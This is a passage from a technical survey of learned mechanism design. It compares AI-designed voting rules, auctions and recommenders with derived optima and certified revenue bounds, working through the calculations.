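Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained recurrent neural networks to imitate their play and their votes. They used policy gradients to find the mechanism that won the most votes from these virtual players, tested it on new people, added the new data to the training set and repeated the process. In the final tests, each of 2,508 people played under both the learned mechanism and one of the three rules, then voted on which to use for a last paid round.

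| Rival rule | Votes for the learned mechanism |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| 1.6 times the player's contribution | 60.8% |
| According to the share of coins contributed | 54.5% |

The learned mechanism resembled the third rule, but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. Under the most unequal endowments, it won 47.4% of votes against that rule, which is not reliably different from an even split. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) also describes an experiment in which 61 former players trained for about an hour to divide the fund and earned £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 people who tried both the learned mechanism and a trained human's division of the fund, 63.3% preferred the learned mechanism.

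*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) later studied a resource that can run out. A planner divided a pool of 200 units among four players, who could keep their share or return some of it, which then grew by 40%. When the planner divided the pool in proportion to what each player had previously returned, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on. A planner trained on simulated players that imitated people also often excluded players, but soon let them back in. With 40 new groups of people, it produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule and less inequality, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The researchers studied what it did and wrote a simple rule that worked about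 as well and that players liked better.

### When simulated players are the wrong players

One objection to this approach is that simulated players may not behave like real ones. Tacchetti and colleagues raise it about the AI Economist, whose plan, by their account, taxed every income level at more than 50% and lower incomes at up to 80%. Few governments would consider such rates. In an early version of the AI Economist paper, volunteers also played under the learned taxes, with results that Tacchetti and colleagues call "somewhat equivocal".

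The best direct evidence comes from the voting study. Koster and colleagues trained a second mechanism in the same way, but with virtual players who maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. It paid mostly the three poorer players, whose votes would make a majority. This failed with real people because the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 people who tried both mechanisms, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations. The two did equally well when all players started with equal amounts, so self-interested players were an adequate model of people in that case but not when starting amounts were unequal.

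Imitation therefore partly answers the objection. In the resource game, the simulated games closely matched the real ones in surplus, inequality and length, even under the learned planner, which the imitated people had never encountered. But Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circularity in the method. Designing a good mechanism requires a good model of how people respond to it, and the data for that model must come from people who have experienced the mechanism. *HCMD-zero* (2022) addresses this by repeating the process. It starts with a random mechanism, collects people's play and votes, trains imitations, improves the mechanism against them, and tests the result with new people to begin the next cycle. After about seven cycles, the mechanism was more popular than strong rules that people had designed.

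Each cycle keeps the imitations close to the behavior that the current mechanism produces, whereas Deep Incentive Design's fixed predictor was not updated. Repeating the cycle does not help with changes that have never appeared in the data, such as a whole group moving from one equilibrium to another. The experiments were also short and the stakes low. Participants in the voting study came from two online platforms and earned up to £8 for half an hour. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the method has no protection against strategic participants. People who knew that their choices would train the next mechanism could play to influence it, for example by refusing to contribute until it offered them more. They would be misrepresenting their type through behavior instead of a report, and none of these training methods penalizes that.

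## Learned mechanisms compared with derived ones

For a few auctions, economists have derived the best possible rule, so researchers can compare a learned auction's revenue with the maximum. For most auctions with several bidders and several items, they have no formula for that maximum. Since June 2026, however, they have been able to calculate the most a truthful auction could earn, at least in small cases.

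### Myerson's auction for one item

In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out how to sell a single item for the highest average revenue when the bidders' values are independent. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, give a short derivation. In a truthful auction, each bidder in effect faces a take-it-or-leave-it price that depends only on the other bids. If the bidder's value lies between 0 and 1, with distribution function $F$ and density $f$, a price of $o$ earns $o(1-F(o))$ on average. Differentiating this expression and integrating it back from 1 gives

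$$o\,(1-F(o))=\int_o^1\Big(x-\frac{1-F(x)}{f(x)}\Big)f(x)\,dx.$$

The term in large brackets is the bidder's virtual value. The integral covers exactly the values at which the bidder buys, so average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner. The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep the item if all virtual values are negative.

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, then $F(v)=v$ and $f(v)=1$, so the virtual value is $2v-1$. With two such bidders, the one with the higher value wins, provided that value is above ½. The best auction is thus a second-price auction with a reserve price of ½. Both values are below ½ a quarter of the time, and the seller then earns nothing. Half of the time only one is above ½, and that bidder pays ½. In the remaining quarter both are above ½, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages ⅔. Revenue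 is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac5{12}\approx0.417.$$

Without a reserve price, the winner always pays the lower value, which averages ⅓. The reserve price raises revenue by 25%, even though the item goes unsold a quarter of the time.

This rule is truthful because a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For some distributions, the virtual value falls as the value rises, so raising a bid could turn a winner into a loser. Myerson's ironing procedure replaces the virtual value with a version that never falls as the value rises.

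Ironing works only if the bidders' values are independent. If they are correlated, a bidder's own bid affects what the seller infers about the other bidder. Suppose all pairs of values are equally likely, except that bidder 2 never values the item above 0.6 when bidder 1 values it above 0.7. If bidder 2's value is 0.6 and bidder 1 bids 0.7, the virtual values are 0.2 for bidder 2 and 0.4 for bidder 1, so bidder 1 wins. If bidder 1 instead bids 0.75, the seller infers that bidder 2's value is at most 0.6. This raises bidder 2's virtual value to 0.6, while bidder 1's is only 0.5, so bidder 1 loses. If bidder 1's true value is 0.75, it would therefore do better to bid 0.7.

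With three or more correlated bidders, even approximating the best deterministic auction is NP-hard. Guo and colleagues therefore use Myerson's rule as a training target. They train a very small network to choose the bidder with the highest virtual value, using a variant of the rule that applies the reserve price afterward. An integer program then checks whether a higher bid could turn a winner into a loser. The target rule usually has a few such flaws, but a small network tends to smooth them out. If any remain, they train on the counterexamples or raise the winner's price until none are left, so the final auction is exactly truthful.

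The table shows how far average revenue falls below what the flawed target rule would earn if everyone bid honestly. Those hypothetical earnings are an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful deterministic auction.

| Bidders | Small verified network | RegretNet, made exactly truthful | Second-price auction with the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
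| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, the truthful version of RegretNet earned less than the textbook auction. The network based on Myerson's theory earned much more than both.

### One buyer and two items

The best mechanism for selling several items is hard to derive, even with a single buyer. In 2006, Manelli and Vincent solved the case of two items worth 0 to 1 each. In their solution, the seller offers either item for ⅔, or both for $(4-\sqrt2)/3\approx0.862$.

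Calculus is enough to find these prices. Let $p$ be the price of one item and $c$ the extra charge for adding the other. A buyer takes a single item if they value it at $p$ or more and the other at less than $c$. They take both if they value each at $c$ or more and the pair at $p+c$ or more. Average revenue is

$$R=2p(1-p)c+(p+c)\Big[(1-c)^2-\tfrac12(p-c)^2\Big].$$

The derivatives with respect to $p$ and $c$ are both zero at the best prices. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $c(6p-4)=0$, so $p=\tfrac23$. Either equation then reduces to $9c^2-12c+2=0$, and the root below $p$ is $c=(2-\sqrt2)/3\approx0.195$. At these prices, 54% of buyers take both items, 13% take one and 33% take neither, and the average revenue is 0.549.

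Selling the items separately for ½ each earns 0.5. The discount on the pair helps because a buyer who values each item at 0.45 would refuse both at ½ each but will pay 0.862 for the two together. The calculation above covers only menus of this shape. Proving that no other menu does better, including menus that sell lotteries, was harder.

A small change in the problem can lead to a very different optimal mechanism. *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching* (2021) tests learned mechanisms on two variants of a two-item sale. If the buyer wants at most one item, the seller should charge about 0.577 for either. If the buyer must receive exactly one, the seller should offer one for free and charge ⅓ for the other.

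Curry and colleagues report that almost nothing is known about the best truthful auction for several bidders and several items. The exception is a 2017 result by Yao for items with only two possible values. No formula exists for two bidders and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1.

### The linear program and its size

If each value can take only a few levels, a linear program can find the best truthful auction without a formula. For every profile $v$ of the bidders' values, it chooses the probability $x_{ij}(v)$ that bidder $i$ receives item $j$, and the payment $p_i(v)$. It maximizes average payments, $\sum_v f(v)\sum_i p_i(v)$, subject to

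$$\sum_j x_{ij}(v)\,v_{ij}-p_i(v)\;\ge\;\sum_j x_{ij}(v_i',v_{-i})\,v_{ij}-p_i(v_i',v_{-i})$$

for every bidder, profile and false report $v_i'$. It also requires that no item is sold more than once. Staying out counts as one of the false reports, which ensures that honest bidders are willing to take part.

With $k$ possible values per item, $n$ bidders and $m$ items, there are $k^{nm}$ profiles. Ten values, three bidders and three items give a billion profiles. Each bidder then has 1,000 possible types, so the program needs about three trillion honesty constraints. Dütting and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve a program with only 15,625 profiles.

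Using fewer value levels makes the problem manageable but can distort the answer. With two bidders and two items, rounding uniformly distributed values up to one of ten levels gives a maximum revenue of 1.021, but no truthful auction for the original values can earn more than 0.892, as the next calculation shows.

### Calculating an upper bound on revenue

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions bound the optimal value of the first. Researchers had used duals to prove that some learned mechanisms were optimal, but they had to construct each one by hand. In a March 2025 survey, Curry and colleagues wrote that an algorithm for constructing them could be extremely useful. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) trained a neural network to do this in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*.

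The dual assigns a multiplier $\lambda_i(v_i,v_i')\ge0$ to bidder $i$ reporting $v_i'$ when the true type is $v_i$, given the other bidders' reports. In a truthful auction, the bidder gets at least as much utility from reporting $v_i$ as from reporting $v_i'$, so adding $\lambda_i$ times the difference to the seller's revenue cannot reduce the total. Maximizing this total over all auctions, truthful or not, therefore gives an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful auction.

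The bound is useless if the total can be infinite, and it can be unless the payments cancel out. They cancel if, for every type,

$$\sum_{v_i'}\lambda_i(v_i,v_i')=f(v)+\sum_{v_i'}\lambda_i(v_i',v_i),$$

where the sum on the left includes staying out. This condition is called flow conservation. Probability enters the network at each type, flows from true types to false ones, and leaves through the option of staying out. No type can send on more or less than it receives.

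Once the payments cancel, each bidder has a virtual value for each item,

$$\Phi_{ij}(v)=v_{ij}-\frac1{f(v)}\sum_{v_i'}\lambda_i(v_i',v_i)\,(v_{ij}'-v_{ij}),$$

and the bound on revenue is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_j\max\big\{0,\max_i\Phi_{ij}(v)\big\}\Big].$$

As in Myerson's auction, each item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if it is positive.

Suppose one buyer values one item at ⅓, ⅔ or 1 with equal probability. Let the flow move down one level at a time, with ⅓ going from the top type to the middle, ⅔ from the middle to the bottom, and all of it leaving from the bottom. The virtual values are then 1, ⅓ and −⅓, so the bound is $(1+\tfrac13)/3=\tfrac49$. Selling at a price of ⅔ earns exactly that. If each type's flow instead leaves immediately, the constraints against misreporting get no weight, and the bound is ⅔, the buyer's average value, which is valid but loose.

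Jiang and colleagues' network takes the other bidders' values as input and outputs the share of each type's flow that goes to every other type and the share that leaves. A small share must always leave, so all the flow eventually leaves. Solving a set of linear equations then gives amounts that conserve flow exactly, apart from rounding error. Gradient descent adjusts the shares to lower the bound. If training goes badly, the bound is loose but still correct.

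The last step is to extend the bound from a grid to continuous values, which Jiang and colleagues call lifting. The grid divides the range of values into cells, and each value rounds up to the top corner of its cell. Every point in a cell copies the flows of its corner, but sends them to the points in the same position in other cells. Lies therefore change values by the same amounts as on the grid. If $w$ is the corner for $v$, the virtual value falls only by the rounding:

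$$\Phi_{ij}(v)=\Phi_{ij}(w)-(w_{ij}-v_{ij}).$$

In the example with three levels, lifting lowers the bound from 0.444 to 0.333. With ten levels, the lifted bound is 0.275, which is closer to the true maximum of 0.25 for values uniform between 0 and 1.

### Learned auctions measured against the bounds

The table compares auctions for two items, with all values uniform between 0 and 1.

| Auction | 2 bidders | 3 bidders |
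|---|---|---|
| A second-price auction for each item | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 1.063 |
| GemNet, exactly truthful | 0.876 | 1.079 |
| Certified maximum for a truthful auction | 0.892 | 1.120 |
| Listed as RegretNet, approximately truthful | 0.908 | 1.111 |

GemNet, which shows each bidder a menu that their own bid cannot affect, is within 1.8% of the maximum with two bidders and within 3.7% with three. It may be closer, because the grid used to compute the upper bound on that maximum makes the bound too high. For Manelli and Vincent's problem, a grid with 50 levels per item gave a bound of 0.558, 1.6% above the optimum of 0.549. A grid with 200 levels reduced the excess to 0.6%. The bound for two bidders also comes from a 50-level grid, so a similar excess would explain most of the 1.8%.

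Wang and colleagues give two figures for GemNet's revenue in this setting, 0.878 and 0.898. The bound also shows that a truthful auction cannot earn 0.898, so the correct figure must be 0.878.

No truthful auction could earn 0.908 either. Jiang and colleagues attribute this figure to RegretNet, but it matches Ivanov and colleagues' result for RegretFormer. In the same test RegretNet earned 0.889, just below the bound. When the permitted regret was ten times smaller, the two networks earned 0.861 and 0.825. Both figures are below GemNet's revenue, so the tighter limit also cost the networks revenue that a truthful auction can earn.

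Measured regret in the 0.908 auction was only about 0.0005 per bidder, but a small regret can allow a much larger gain in revenue. With one buyer and two items, RegretNet earned 0.572, 4% more than the true maximum, with a measured regret of 0.0007. The one-bidder formula in *Auction learning as a two-player game* allows revenue of up to 0.589 at that regret. A seller who compares auctions by revenue alone will therefore tend to favor the ones that reward lying. But with three bidders, the revenue listed for RegretNet is below the certified maximum, so the bound does not show that this revenue depends on regret.

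Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on Yao's auctions, where the optimum is known. Their bounds matched it to four decimal places in all seven cases. RegretNet's revenue exceeded the optimum in six of them.

Derived auctions also do well on this scale. Running Myerson's auction separately for each item earns at least 93% of the maximum with two bidders and 95% with three. GemNet adds about 5% to this revenue with two bidders and 1.6% with three. Dütting and colleagues note that separate auctions become optimal as the number of bidders grows. GemNet's advantage is larger with more items. With two bidders and five items, it earns 11% more than separate auctions.

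The certificates assume that the seller knows the distribution of values, that bidders' values are independent, and that a set of items is worth the sum of its parts. The bound covers only auctions where honesty is a dominant strategy, so an auction that is only Bayesian incentive compatible might earn more. Lifting also requires uniform values. For other distributions, Jiang and colleagues prove a bound with a correction that shrinks as the grid gets finer, but the correction is too large to be useful on coarse grids. For one skewed distribution, they report only the bound for the grid itself, which is not a certificate for continuous values. The program must also evaluate every profile on the grid. Two bidders and two items with 50 levels make 6.25 million profiles, and each further item multiplies this by 2,500.

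### Comparisons for advice without payments

A designer who can only give advice can compare a learned recommender with the best communication equilibrium, which a linear program can find in small games. The program's unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of recommendations for each profile of reported types, and one round of ReMBo's version of Chicken has only 16 of them.

If the two types are equally likely, no mediator can do better than the private rule described earlier, under which risk-averse players yield and risk-takers dare. If only one player in four is a risk-taker, risk-averse players no longer obey that rule, and the best plan uses random advice. When two risk-averse players meet, a coin toss decides who dares. When a risk-averse player meets a risk-taker, the mediator tells the risk-averse one to yield with 75% probability and to dare otherwise.

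The collisions remove risk-averse players' incentive to lie about their type. A risk-averse player who reports being a risk-taker now sometimes faces an opponent who dares, and averages 1.69, the same as from reporting truthfully. Welfare is 3.59, compared with 3.88 if the mediator knew the types. ReMBo cannot learn this plan because its advice is public and never random.

The program grows as quickly as the one for auctions. With ten drivers, three destinations and three roads, it has about 3.5 billion unknowns even if each driver chooses only once. Zhang and colleagues' zero-sum training can handle larger games, but its guarantees still require a finite game tree.

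Kearns and colleagues' mediator, which is derived from theory, suits very large groups and needs no training. Its proven limit on the gain from cheating is about 5.6 times lower for 10,000 drivers than for ten. But the mediator is designed to reach an equilibrium, which may be far from the best outcome. A learned recommender like ReMBo is trained directly for high welfare and can handle small groups and many steps, but it has no proven limit on what players could gain by cheating.

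No certificate like Jiang and colleagues' exists for the stochastic games that ReMBo trains on. A designer could again assign weights to a set of deviations and look for the mechanism with the highest total. This is easy in an auction, where the program gives each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, but in a stochastic game it requires finding the best joint policy for all the players over the whole game. Reinforcement learning would usually find a policy somewhat below the best, so the result would not be an upper bound. A simpler bound is the welfare the designer could reach by dictating everyone's actions, but it ignores incentives and can be far too high.

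A designer would also need an upper limit on what players can gain under the learned advice. That requires an exact best response to every lie, but ReMBo's critics provide only estimates. Exact methods could compute these responses for a few drivers and a few states, but not for 30 cars with continuous positions.

### Mechanisms written as code

A seller can read Myerson's rule or a menu of prices, but sees only the weights of a trained network. Tools such as the sparse autoencoder that Kong and colleagues applied to an auction recover only part of what a network does. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) proposes having a language model write the mechanism as a short program instead.

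The designer leaves one function blank, such as the rule that picks the winner, and the language model fills it in. Fixed code then makes the mechanism truthful by raising the winner's price to the bid above which that bidder always wins. A simulation measures average revenue, and the program adds the new function to a database. The next prompt includes earlier functions from the database for the model to combine or change.

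In the first test, the model had to find a formula for ranking two independent bidders, using only each bid and its distribution. GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a function that always returned zero and reached Myerson's virtual value after about 200 attempts. Stronger models, including GPT-4o, produced it within two attempts and attributed it to Myerson. When Liu and colleagues removed the prompt's description of GPT-4o as an expert in mechanism design, it also searched step by step. Only the slower searches are evidence that the method can discover a rule, because the quick answers reproduced a known one.

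A more demanding test was to return VCG payments to the bidders without encouraging them to lie. With two identical items and four bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, VCG collects 0.8 on average. An existing hand-derived rule pays each bidder half of the lowest bid among the others, and it returned 0.494 in the test. The language model's best program returned 0.584. Its best program for imitating a trained RegretNet returned 0.592, while the network itself returned 0.625. This readable program kept about three quarters of the network's improvement over the hand-derived rule.

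For two correlated bidders, the written rules and Myerson's auction with ironing both earned 0.3857, while RegretNet earned 0.3878. Liu and colleagues used models from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Learned rules have also helped theorists directly. Shen and colleagues' proof about three-option menus began with a menu that a network had found. Curry and colleagues mention learned rules for automated market makers that the rules' designers later proved optimal. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023) applies RochetNet to a seller of information. In two settings with known solutions, the network recovered the optimal menus, with revenues of 0.125 and 0.167. The paper also uses the network to conjecture what the best menus might look like in settings that the theory does not yet cover.

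### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Guarantee | Prior | Scale | Decisions over time | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's formula | Truthful and optimal | Needed for revenue, not for honesty | Any number of bidders, one item | No | A short formula |
| Linear program | Truthful and optimal on its grid | Needed for revenue, not for honesty | Two bidders and two items with ten levels | Small game trees | A large table of numbers |
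| RegretNet | None beyond the lies a search finds | Needed for revenue and for the regret estimate | Five bidders and ten items | No | Hard to read |
| GemNet | Truthful, near-optimal in two certified cases | Needed for revenue, not for honesty | Two bidders and ten items | No | A menu for each bidder |
| Code from a language model | Truthful after the repair step | Needed for performance, not for honesty | Four bidders and two identical items | No | A few lines of code |
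| ReMBo | None | Needed for welfare and honesty | 30 drivers | Yes | Hard to read |
| Mediator for large games | Small gain from cheating | Not needed | Best with thousands of players | No | An algorithm with a proof |

A wrong prior can remove the advantage of an optimal mechanism. Suppose a seller believes that two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and sets Myerson's reserve price of 0.50, but the values are really uniform between 0 and 0.6. The auction earns 0.154 on average. It would earn 0.20 with no reserve price and 0.25 with the correct reserve price of 0.30. The bidders still do best by bidding their true values, so the seller can learn the true distribution from their bids and correct the reserve price.

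A recommender that gives players reason to report honestly only under a particular prior has no protection if that prior is wrong. Suppose the designer uses the private rule in Chicken, believing that half of the players are risk-takers, when only a quarter are. Risk-averse players will start to dare. Their actions will then look like those of risk-takers, so the designer could conclude that risk-takers are more common than expected, when they are actually less common.
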